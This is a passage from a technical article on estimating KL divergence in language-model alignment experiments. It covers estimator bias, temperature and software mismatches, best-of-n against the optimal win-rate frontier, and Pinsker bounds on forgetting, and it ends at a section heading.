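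Even then, k₃ can mislead if the aligned policy has almost stopped using a token that the reference policy often uses. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two tokens half the time, while the aligned policy picks one of them 99.5% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.662 nats, but k₃ is 0.191 for the common token and 94 for the rare one. k₃ is correct on average, but twenty samples will miss the rare token nine times out of ten, and the estimate will then be 0.191, far below the true value. The same samples give 0.688 with k₁.

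### Results on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues tested the plain and Rao-Blackwellised estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, and sampled 4,000 responses per prompt. Both estimators averaged 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellised one, so the plain estimator would need about twice as many responses to be as precise.

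The control variate in k₃ has a weight of 1, which gave estimates averaging 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Choosing the weight to minimise variance brought the average back to 6.76 nats, but the estimates were no less noisy than those of the plain estimator. In the normal model, the best weight at 6.76 nats is about 0.00002, which effectively removes the control variate.

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in r. Rare responses that never appeared in the sample could have the same effect. The 0.48-nat gap implies that r averaged 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. In the normal model, half of r's average at this divergence comes from a group of responses that the aligned policy produces about once in 8,500 draws, so 4,000 samples would usually include none. The instability was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the aligned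 policy occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model would have assigned a high probability.

Amini and colleagues applied the control variate to whole responses, so this result is not evidence against the per-token version of k₃. It also doesn't show that the plain estimator is inadequate for plotting a curve, since that estimator's standard deviation was 0.16 nats, about 2% of the KL divergence, even with one response per prompt. However, this standard deviation doesn't include the variation between prompts, because every repetition used the same 512 prompts.

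### Measurement and training are separate problems

The choice of estimator also matters during training, because using a KL penalty requires estimating its gradient. Amini and colleagues derived a Rao-Blackwellised version of the gradient estimator and trained 18 models with it and 18 with the plain version, using penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellised version made up 76% of the points on the joint frontier of reward against KL, and 95% of those below 5 nats.

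These percentages reflect better training rather than more accurate measurement. In a related test with five runs per version, models trained with the new gradient had more consistent rewards and KL divergences, and the overall trend was the same regardless of which estimator was used to measure the KL. However, the share of frontier points does not measure how much higher the reward was, and the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

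An estimator can have the correct average and still give the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with k₁ or k₃. They either subtracted the estimate from the reward or added it to the loss and let the software differentiate it:

| Estimator | Where it enters training | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
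|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k₁ | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k₃ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k₃ | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting k₁ in the loss only adds noise, because its gradient is zero on average. GRPO usually puts k₃ in the loss. Training this way was stable, but models trained with the correct gradient performed better, including on science questions unlike the training problems. Zhang and Ba show that k₂, by contrast, gives a biased KL value but the correct gradient for the KL at each token.

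Two runs described as GRPO with the same β may therefore have optimised different objectives. The resulting difference in win rate is real and belongs on the graph, but every method's KL divergence should be measured separately after training, because the values in training logs can be systematically wrong. Amini and colleagues note that common PPO software takes the policy's log-probabilities from a copy saved before the latest updates. On average, the logged KL is therefore lower than the true value by the KL divergence between the current policy and that copy.

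### Scoring a policy that did not write the responses

The same kind of error occurs whenever the responses come from one policy and the log-probabilities from another. If a policy s writes the responses and the experimenter scores them with π, the plain estimator has the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,\pi).$$

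It therefore understates the distance of the policy that wrote the responses by exactly KL(s‖π).

Sampling temperature is a common cause. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At 0.5, the software squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so in the two-token example the aligned policy's probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.94 and 0.06. The judge evaluates responses from this sharper policy, whose KL divergence from the reference is 0.469 nats. If the experimenter averages log ratios calculated without the temperature, the estimate is 0.388 nats. The shortfall of 0.081 nats is the KL divergence of the sharper policy from the aligned policy at temperature 1.

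The KL divergence of the policy at temperature 1 is 0.193, so 0.388 is not correct for that policy either. With the same mismatch, k₃ averages 0.124. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* documentation warns that k₃ estimates neither direction of KL divergence if the tokens come from a different distribution from the one being scored. A large disagreement between k₁ and per-token k₃ on the same responses can therefore indicate a mismatch, provided the sample is large enough.

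This mistake is easy to make with common software. The popular serving program vLLM by default returns log-probabilities computed before temperature and other sampling adjustments, according to its *v1 guide*, and users have to select a different mode to get the adjusted values. The sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also scores tokens without a temperature, which is correct only if the model generated them at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens.

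The simplest solution is to sample responses at temperature 1 and use the same responses to measure both the win rate and the KL divergence. If the experimenter samples at a lower temperature, the aligned policy's log probabilities should be computed at that temperature too. The same applies to the reference policy if the responses it gave the judge were sampled at that temperature. Leaving the temperature out of both calculations can hide a real change. For example, before training, the aligned policy has the same weights as the reference, so its measured KL divergence would be exactly zero nats even if it were sampled at temperature 0.5, which changes its distribution.

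#### Top-p sampling and the *PO study

Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely next tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p, and then rescales their probabilities. With p = 0.95, the rescaling raises each remaining token's log-probability by at most log(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. Ignoring the rescaling can understate the KL divergence by up to 13 nats for a 256-token response. Applying top-p to the reference policy makes the KL divergence infinite if the aligned policy can produce even one token that the truncated reference cannot.

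In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length. They generated responses from Phi-3 Medium models at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95 and a limit of 256 tokens. They define KL divergence as the difference in log-probabilities between the trained and starting models, summed over the samples, but do not say whether these log-probabilities were computed with the temperature or top-p applied.

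The best DPO model had a reported KL divergence of 55.0, compared with 40.7 for LN-DPO and 43.6 for SimPO. DPO's responses averaged 119.8 tokens, so omitting the top-p adjustment alone could understate its KL divergence by up to 6 nats. Omitting the temperature adjustment could have a larger or smaller effect. DPO would probably still have the largest KL divergence, because the other methods' errors should be in the same direction. But the 2.9-nat difference between LN-DPO and SimPO is too small to interpret without knowing how the log-probabilities were calculated.

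### Differences between serving and training software

Researchers often generate responses with fast serving software such as vLLM and score them with training software. Even with matching decoding settings, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the differences to numerical precision, the order of additions, and the low-level routines each program uses.

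*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured the KL divergence of an unmodified vLLM setup from the training software at 0.0008 nats per token. This equals the shortfall in the formula above if the experimenter scores both models with the training software. At that rate, the error is 0.16 nats for a 200-token response but 8 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

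Log-probabilities from the serving and training software can differ much more at individual tokens than on average. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1.0. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the serving software but as low as 0.01 in the training software. Such a token changes a response's log ratio by about 3.7 nats if the experimenter takes the aligned policy's log-probabilities from one program and the reference policy's from the other.

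Yu and colleagues found that the differences stayed close to zero in an ordinary dense model but reached extreme values in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their component networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which components the model selects. The extreme values are especially harmful to k₃ because it exponentiates the log ratio.

Scoring both models with the same program and precision avoids most of this problem. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to remove the mismatch entirely, using matching routines that made vLLM and a training program produce identical probabilities, with a KL divergence of zero between them.

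The mismatch can also lower the win rate of reinforcement learning, which uses both programs during training. In the *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* experiments, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached a training reward of 0.753 with matching software. With vLLM, its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem, so comparing it with reinforcement learning may partly measure the quality of the reinforcement-learning software.

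### Units, direction and length limits

A KL divergence can refer to a whole response or to an average token, and the choice can change a ranking. Dividing the figures from the *PO comparison by the average response length gives:

| Method | KL per response (nats) | Average length (tokens) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 119.8 | 0.46 |
| LN-DPO | 40.7 | 100.8 | 0.40 |
| SimPO | 43.6 | 92.4 | 0.47 |

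SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO against the starting model. Its KL divergence was also lower when measured per response, which made it better on both axes, but slightly higher when measured per token, which left no clear winner. The per-response value is the right one for comparisons with best-of-n and for the theoretical limits on reward and win rate, because both concern distributions over whole responses. A per-token value makes a method look closer to the reference if it spreads the same divergence over longer responses.

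The direction of the divergence also matters. The correct direction, KL(π‖π_ref), gives 0.20 and 0.35 nats for policies A and B in the earlier three-response example. The opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses and gives 0.23 and 0.25 nats, so most of the difference between the policies disappears. The two directions are easy to confuse because machine-learning papers usually call KL(π‖π_ref) the "reverse" KL.

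A programming error can also swap the two models. With k₁, the swap only changes the sign, so the experimenter will probably notice a large negative result. The error is easier to miss with k₃ because the result stays positive. In the two-token example, the swapped k₃ averages 0.167, which matches neither direction's true KL divergence (0.193 and 0.223).

A length limit excludes any divergence after the cut-off. If the judge sees only the first 256 tokens, the KL divergence over those tokens is the correct value to plot. But if the judge sees full responses while the KL calculation stops at 256 tokens, the plotted value is too low, especially for methods whose models write longer responses.

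The calculation must also include the token that ends a response. Suppose the reference policy stops at a certain point half the time and the aligned policy stops there 80% of the time. The choice between stopping and continuing contributes 0.193 nats, as in the two-token example. If the software omits the end token but still counts the cases in which the response continues, the plain estimator gives −0.183 nats.

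### How a KL error changes a ranking

An error in the KL estimate matters most where the win-rate curve is steep. On the idealised best-of-n curve, the win rate rises from 80.0% at n = 4 to 88.9% at n = 8, or about 16 percentage points per nat. Between n = 64 and n = 128, it rises by only about 1 point per nat. An error of 0.2 nats therefore changes a comparison by about 3 points in the first range and 0.2 points in the second.

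Suppose two methods follow this curve, but the experimenter understates one method's KL divergence by 17%, as in the temperature example. At a true divergence of 1.20 nats, that method wins 88.9% of comparisons. The experimenter plots it at 1.00 nats, where the other method wins 86.3%, so it appears to lead by 2.6 points although the methods are equally good. The same error would make a method that is 2 points worse appear slightly better.

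Past the peak of an overoptimised curve, understating a method's KL divergence makes the method look worse instead of better, because the experimenter compares its win rate with a higher point on the other method's curve.

Chance errors are easier to control. In the normal model, with one response to each of N prompts, the plain estimator has a standard error of √(2K/N), ignoring differences between prompts. With 256 prompts, this is about 0.09 nats at a divergence of 1 nat and 0.28 nats at 10 nats. On the idealised curve, an error of 0.09 nats changes the win rate by a little over 1 percentage point at 1 nat and almost nothing at 10 nats. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator is therefore most useful at low KL, where a small error in KL has the most effect on the win rate.

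An error that affects all trained models equally may not change their order, but it can still distort a comparison with best-of-n. If an experimenter ignores the sampling temperature when scoring trained models, their measured KL divergences will be too low. This adds to the advantage they already have when the usual formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n.

### What a paper should report

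A reader needs the following information to judge a win-rate curve:

- The reference model, the direction of the KL divergence, and its value in nats per response, along with the average response length so that readers can calculate the value per token.
- The estimator, and whether it applies to each token or to the whole response. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator is the best default when the full next-token distributions are available, and k₁ is a sound alternative.
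- The number of prompts and of responses per prompt, with a standard error that includes the variation between prompts.
- The temperature, top-p value and length limit for the judged responses, and whether the log-probabilities include these settings and the end token.
- The software and numerical precision used to generate and score responses. If different programs score the two models, the paper should also give the KL divergence that this procedure reports between the reference model and itself.
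- The source of the KL values for best-of-n, whether an estimator or the formula that gives an upper bound.
- The change in each win-rate gap if the KL values move by their estimated error.

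## The best result possible at each KL divergence

Even accurately measured curves only compare methods with each other. If PPO has a higher win rate than DPO at some KL divergence, both may still be far below the highest win rate possible there. The frontier, the best result possible at each KL divergence, shows how much room for improvement remains. A formula gives this limit for win rates, whatever the model, and experimenters can estimate the limit for average reward from the reference policy's responses before training.

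### The policy with the highest win rate

A policy's win rate is the average of its responses' calibrated rewards, C(x, y), which are their chances of beating a random reference response. Maximising that average under a KL penalty has the same kind of solution as for any other reward, an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{c\,C(x,y)}, \qquad c = 1/\beta.$$

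Only the order of the responses matters, so two reward models that rank them identically have the same optimal policy.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a poor, a fair and a good response with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. They print calibrated rewards of 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, but their own definition gives 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. The corrected values average 0.5 under the reference policy, as they must, while the printed ones average 0.635. With the corrected values, three selection rules compare with the optimum as follows:

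| Selection rule | Probabilities (poor, fair, good) | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 | 0.145 | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Best-of-3 | 0.03, 0.70, 0.27 | 0.315 | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 0, 0.86, 0.14 | 0.357 | 65.0% | 70.2% |

Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold of fair or better has a lower win rate than best-of-3, despite a higher KL divergence. It removes every poor response but leaves fair responses six times as common as good ones, as they were in the reference policy. The optimal policy at the same KL divergence still gives poor responses about 5% of the time, but it gives good ones 36% of the time, compared with 14% for rewind-and-repeat.

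Policies with similar win rates at the same KL divergence can still behave differently. At 0.145 nats, the optimal policy gives the good response 24% of the time and the poor one 12%, while best-of-2 gives them 19% and 9% of the time. Someone who mainly wants to avoid poor responses might prefer best-of-2, although its win rate is slightly lower.

### A ceiling for every model

When a prompt has a very large number of possible responses and none is common, their ranks lie evenly between 0 and 1. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the frontier for this case. Their result simplifies to

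$$W = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = cW - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

Increasing c from zero traces the whole curve. In the same limit, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons, and the usual formula gives its KL divergence exactly:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
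| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is widest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point.

No policy can exceed this curve on any prompt when its opponent is the reference policy. Each possible response can be given an interval on the line of ranks, as in the derivation of the best-of-n formula. Spreading a response's probability evenly over its interval changes neither the win rate nor the KL divergence, so every policy over a few responses has an equivalent in the many-response case. Common responses can therefore only lower the frontier. In the three-response example, the highest possible win rate at 0.145 nats is 63.2%, while the ceiling is 65.3%. Because the curve is concave, the average win rate over a set of prompts also cannot exceed the ceiling at their average KL divergence.

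The same limit on win rate applies when a judge's preferences are inconsistent (A over B, B over C, but C over A), as long as swapping the two responses swaps the verdict. Wins and losses within any group of reference responses must balance, so the group averages a 50% win rate against itself. The top 10% of responses can therefore average at most a 95% win rate against random reference responses, even if they always beat the other 90%. A consistent ranking without ties already gives them 95%.

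The ceiling is therefore a useful check on published results. At 0.1 nats it is 62.8%, while the square-root bound is 72%. If a paper reports a 70% win rate against the reference policy at 0.1 nats, and the excess over 62.8% is too large to be chance, either the KL estimate or the comparison is wrong.

The ceiling is of little use at larger KL divergences, because it reaches 86.5% at 1 nat, 95.0% at 2 and 98.2% at 3. In the experiments of He and colleagues, DPO won 84.9% of comparisons at a reported 16.85 nats, although 0.9 nats could in principle be enough for that win rate. The difference of about 16 nats doesn't measure DPO's inefficiency, because DPO did not train on the judge's verdicts, and random errors by the judge would lower the win rate that any policy could achieve. Measuring how far a trained policy falls short requires a frontier for the particular model and reward.

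### Why best-of-n comes so close

Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability at rank v by $nv^{n-1}$, while the optimal policy multiplies it by a factor proportional to $e^{cv}$. Near the top rank, v = 1, log v is approximately v − 1, so $v^{n-1}$ is also close to an exponential function of v. When n is large, almost all selected responses come from this region, so the two policies are nearly the same.

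Best-of-n and the win-rate optimum are the same at n = 1, when both are the reference policy, and in the limit of large n, when both always return the best response. They also have the same win-rate curve when the reward has only two levels, as in the earlier two-outcome example. With evenly spaced ranks and any other n, best-of-n has a slightly lower win rate than the optimum at the same KL divergence.

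For average reward, the match depends on how the rewards are distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n is exactly the optimal policy only if

$$P_{\text{ref}}(\text{reward} \le r) = e^{(r-b)/(\beta(n-1))} \quad \text{for } r \le b,$$

where b is the highest possible reward. This is the distribution for which raising a response's rank to the power n − 1 is the same as tilting by its reward. Normally distributed rewards don't satisfy the condition. With them, best-of-4 gains about 91% of the highest possible increase in reward at its KL divergence, and best-of-10,000 gains about 95%.

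The same work also considers long responses, assuming that each token depends only on a limited context and that the total reward is a sum of local rewards. It proves that if n grows exponentially with length, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy shrinks to zero as responses get longer. The KL divergence over the whole response can still keep growing. The result also requires many samples, about 22,000 for a 200-token response at 0.05 nats per token.

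Randomising n can close most of the remaining gap. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, then returns the best. Its KL divergence exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007 nats. At 0.64 nats, that difference amounts to at most 0.14 percentage points of win rate. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the result assumes uniformly distributed rewards. Ranks are uniformly distributed when no response is common, so the result applies to win rates on open-ended prompts but not automatically to raw reward scores.

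These comparisons all assume that the reward used for selection agrees with the judge. Sriraman and Block instead study how well any method can do with a limited number of samples and an imperfect reward model. They prove that best-of-n achieves the optimal guarantee on win rate if n is well chosen and the reward model disagrees with the true preferences on few pairs. But best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors if n is too large. They propose a variant that limits how much more likely a response can become, and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

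### The highest average reward

The exponential tilt also gives an exact expression for the highest possible gain in average reward. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

The average of the left-hand side is KL(π*‖π_ref) over the optimal policy's responses and −KL(π_ref‖π*) over the reference policy's. Subtracting one average from the other removes Z and gives the main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues:

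$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, and they write λ for the penalty coefficient β. In the three-response example with β = 0.5 and calibrated rewards, the two KL divergences are 0.114 and 0.120 nats. Half their sum is 0.117, which matches the increase in win rate from 50% to 61.7%.

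Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the theorem as an improvement on the square-root bound. The theorem is exact and makes no assumption about the reward's distribution. The bound is still useful because it requires only the KL divergence and the spread of the rewards, whereas the theorem requires the optimal policy. When rewards are normally distributed, the two results agree.

To make the limit computable, they rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

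$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

An experimenter can then estimate the frontier without training a model:

1. Draw m responses to a prompt from the reference policy and score each one.
2. Choose a β and give response i the weight $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$.
3. Subtract the plain average reward from the weighted average to estimate the gain.
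4. Calculate $\sum_i w_i\log(mw_i)$, which estimates the optimal policy's KL divergence.
5. Average both estimates over prompts, then repeat with other values of β.

The weights can come from one reward model and the scores in step 3 from another, so a team with a trusted gold reward can predict how well several proxy rewards would work before training on any of them. The paper's definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, but the proof places them correctly.

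The KL estimate in step 4 is at most log m, and it equals log m when a single response has all the weight.

### Four methods compared with the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They estimated each frontier from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, with β between 0.01 and 10. The highest gains in average reward within the range of each frontier were:

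| | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

These maxima may occur at different KL divergences, but the full curves show the same pattern. Best-of-n is close to the limit throughout, and the trained methods are well below it.

#### Best-of-n at the high end

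Best-of-n and the limit agree closely in the table partly because of how the limit is estimated. With 10,000 samples, the KL estimate can't exceed 9.21 nats, so an estimate of 9.14 means that nearly all the weight is on the highest-scoring response. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, so the values 2.764 and 2.722 measure almost the same thing.

The estimated limit is probably too low at this end as well. In an appendix, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that frontiers estimated from 10 or 100 samples understate the achievable reward and stop at too small a KL divergence. Estimates from 10,000 samples should have the same problem near 9.21 nats. They also acknowledge that their estimators converge slowly at small β, where a few high-reward samples dominate. If rewards were normally distributed, best-of-10,000 would be about 5% below the true limit.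 Its KL divergence would be at most 8.21 nats, so it would not reach the end of the BeaverTails range.

The evidence is better at lower KL divergences. Frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlapped across most of the range, although 1,000 samples cannot give a KL estimate above 6.91 nats. The KL values for best-of-n came from an estimator proposed by Beirami and colleagues. It overestimates KL on average, so measurement error is unlikely to explain why best-of-n looks so good at lower divergences.

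#### The shortfall of the trained methods

The paper does not explain how the KL divergence of the PPO, GRPO and DPO checkpoints was measured, even in the appendix that describes those runs. This omission matters because some of the PPO runs used temperatures as low as 0.3, and a mismatch in temperature can distort the estimate. But the common measurement errors usually make the KL divergence look too small, so correcting them would probably widen the gap between the trained methods and the limit.

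Selecting the best run cannot explain the shortfall either, because it favours the trained methods, but inadequate tuning could. Each run's highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across 13 PPO runs on BeaverTails, and from 0.011 to 0.214 across 15 on TL;DR. Because results are this sensitive to the settings, a better PPO run may well exist. The main graph also leaves out the two best PPO runs on TL;DR because their curves were noisy.

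DPO's results point to a similar problem. On BeaverTails its best run used the smallest β and learning rate in the sweep, and on TL;DR it used the largest of each, so a wider sweep might find better settings. DPO also trained on preference pairs rather than on the reward model that scored the results, so part of its shortfall may come from disagreement between the two.

The ranking of PPO and GRPO is uncertain. Across five random seeds, GRPO had the higher maximum gain on both tasks, but PPO had the larger area under its curve on both. On TL;DR, PPO's areas reached 2.4. Over 7.96 nats, that would require an average gain of 0.30, which is more than PPO's highest reported gain. The areas must therefore cover a wider range of KL divergences or use a different scale, and they can't be used to determine which method is better at a given KL.

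Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the shortfall as a structural limitation of these methods. The experiments show that the tested runs were inefficient, but not that training must be. They cite work in which calibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and suggest that generating few fresh responses per prompt during training may also contribute to the shortfall.

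### When the reward model is wrong

The limit describes what is possible when the same reward is used for optimisation and scoring. If a proxy reward differs from the gold reward by an error e(y), optimising the proxy multiplies each response's weight by an additional factor proportional to $e^{e(y)/\beta}$. An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, before rescaling. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes the same error far more damaging.

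Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the resulting loss of gold reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The weights do grow this way, but if the gold reward has a finite range, the loss cannot exceed that range.

They also prove that if k reward models have independent errors that average to zero, averaging the models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√k. Adding models does not remove errors that they all share, which can arise from the way preference data are collected. Suppose raters compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. The reward model could then add any positive constant to the reward of every step-by-step answer without getting any comparison wrong, and the optimal policy would favour that style for no good reason. This part of the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on imperfect rewards.

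*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports that soft best-of-n (the randomised variant) was less prone to overoptimisation than ordinary best-of-n in experiments with several proxy rewards, particularly when the proxy was poor. So the selection rule nearest to the proxy's frontier is not necessarily the best for the gold reward.

### How the same average KL can be spread over prompts

The horizontal axis usually shows the KL divergence averaged over prompts, and policies with the same average can differ in how they spread it across prompts. Suppose one policy is 1 nat from the reference on every prompt, while another is 0.1 nats away on half of them and 1.9 on the rest. Both average 1 nat, but the highest possible win rate is 86.5% for the even policy and 78.6% for the uneven one. The uneven policy also changes some answers much more than the average suggests.

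For win rates on open-ended prompts, spreading KL divergence evenly across prompts is optimal because every prompt has the same frontier. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n automatically spreads it evenly, since its KL divergence on these prompts depends only on n. Both the optimal policy and best-of-n have a lower KL divergence on prompts with few likely answers. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.65 nats on an open-ended prompt and 0.42 on a prompt with two equally likely answers. For best-of-4, the values are 0.64 and 0.46.

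For average reward, the best way to divide the KL divergence among prompts depends on how much the rewards vary on each one. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and the average KL divergence is limited to 2 nats. If each prompt gets 2 nats, the average reward rises by at most 4. The optimal policy uses the same β for both prompts, which gives 0.4 nats to the first and 3.6 to the second, and raises the average reward by 4.47.

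Best-of-n with the same n on every prompt can't make this adjustment. It still came close to the limit in the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, so spreading KL evenly across prompts seems to have made the result only slightly worse on those two tasks. A trained policy's KL could have been spread less effectively, but checking this would require KL values for individual prompts. Experimenters should report how those values vary as well as their average.

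*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) varies the number of samples across prompts to save computation. It first draws a few responses to estimate each prompt's reward distribution, then uses the estimates to allocate the remaining samples. The KL divergence will therefore also vary across prompts. Putting the average n into the best-of-n formula would give the wrong average KL divergence, because log n does not grow in proportion to n.

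### Computing cost

A graph of win rate against KL divergence does not show how much computation each response takes. For best-of-n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt, each scored by the reward model, to approach the limit at high KL divergence, and they call this impractical for deployment. With a training-based method, developers train the model once, and it then generates one response per prompt.

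The method with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence can also require more computation. On open-ended prompts, best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach a 95% win rate, at 2.00 nats. Rewind-and-repeat needs only 10 on average, at 2.30 nats. Accepting the additional 0.3 nats would save almost half the computation on average, although the number of draws varies and will exceed 30 about 4% of the time. Beirami and colleagues therefore leave open which method gives the best combination of reward, KL divergence and computation.

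Another way to save computation is to train a model to imitate best-of-n. *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), presents one such method. Gui and colleagues tested another, BoNBoN, on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They sampled eight responses to each training prompt and kept the best and the worst. BoNBoN's loss raises the probability of the best response and pushes the log ratio between the two towards its theoretical value under best-of-8.

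On dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than DPO and IPO, including versions of both trained on the same best and worst responses. Imitating only the best responses barely improved on the reference policy. These results are further evidence that trained methods fall short of the best possible result partly because of their loss functions and training targets. But Gui and colleagues did not compare BoNBoN with PPO or GRPO, and the reward model that selected the training responses also judged the results.

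A policy trained to imitate best-of-8 also does not match it exactly. BoNBoN, one such imitation, won about 85% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 88.9% for ideal best-of-8. BoNBoN's KL divergence therefore has to be measured from its own responses, not calculated from the formula for best-of-8.

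## Does KL divergence measure what a model loses?

If the judge scoring the responses is reliable, a method's shortfall from the frontier matters only if a smaller KL divergence helps the model keep more of its original abilities. This is mathematically guaranteed only when the divergence is very small, and only on the prompts used to measure it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether KL divergence predicts losses beyond those prompts.

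### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose a test scores each response between 0 and 1. Let q be the reference policy's average score on a prompt, and p the aligned policy's. One can treat a score as the probability of passing, so the earlier limit on the share of responses with some property also applies to average scores: p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is at most the KL divergence. This expression and its slope are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative in p, which is 1/(p(1 − p)), is never below 4. The expression is therefore at least 2(p − q)², which gives Pinsker's inequality:

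$$|p-q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The same limit holds for averages over prompts, because the square root is concave. It also holds for KL in the opposite direction, since swapping the policies leaves |p − q| unchanged.

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, an average score can change by at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 22 points at 0.1 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats, and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer excludes any change. The original inequality is tighter, but it also barely limits the change at the several nats common in published comparisons.

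The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the average, and the model can change a lot on a few of those prompts while the average stays small. If 1% of the prompts are arithmetic questions, an overall average of 0.1 nats allows an average of 10 nats on those questions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a version of Pinsker's inequality for models that learn several tasks in turn. The loss on an old task is at most

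$$B\sqrt{Hk/2},$$

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and k is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. With 200-token responses, the bound is already useless at 0.01 nats per token.

The usual KL penalty is computed on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that it can stand in for KL on the old task's prompts only when the two sets of prompts are similar. They trained vision-language models on five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning made the models forget earlier tasks, and GRPO's KL penalty hindered learning of new tasks without preventing the forgetting.

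### Evidence that KL predicts forgetting

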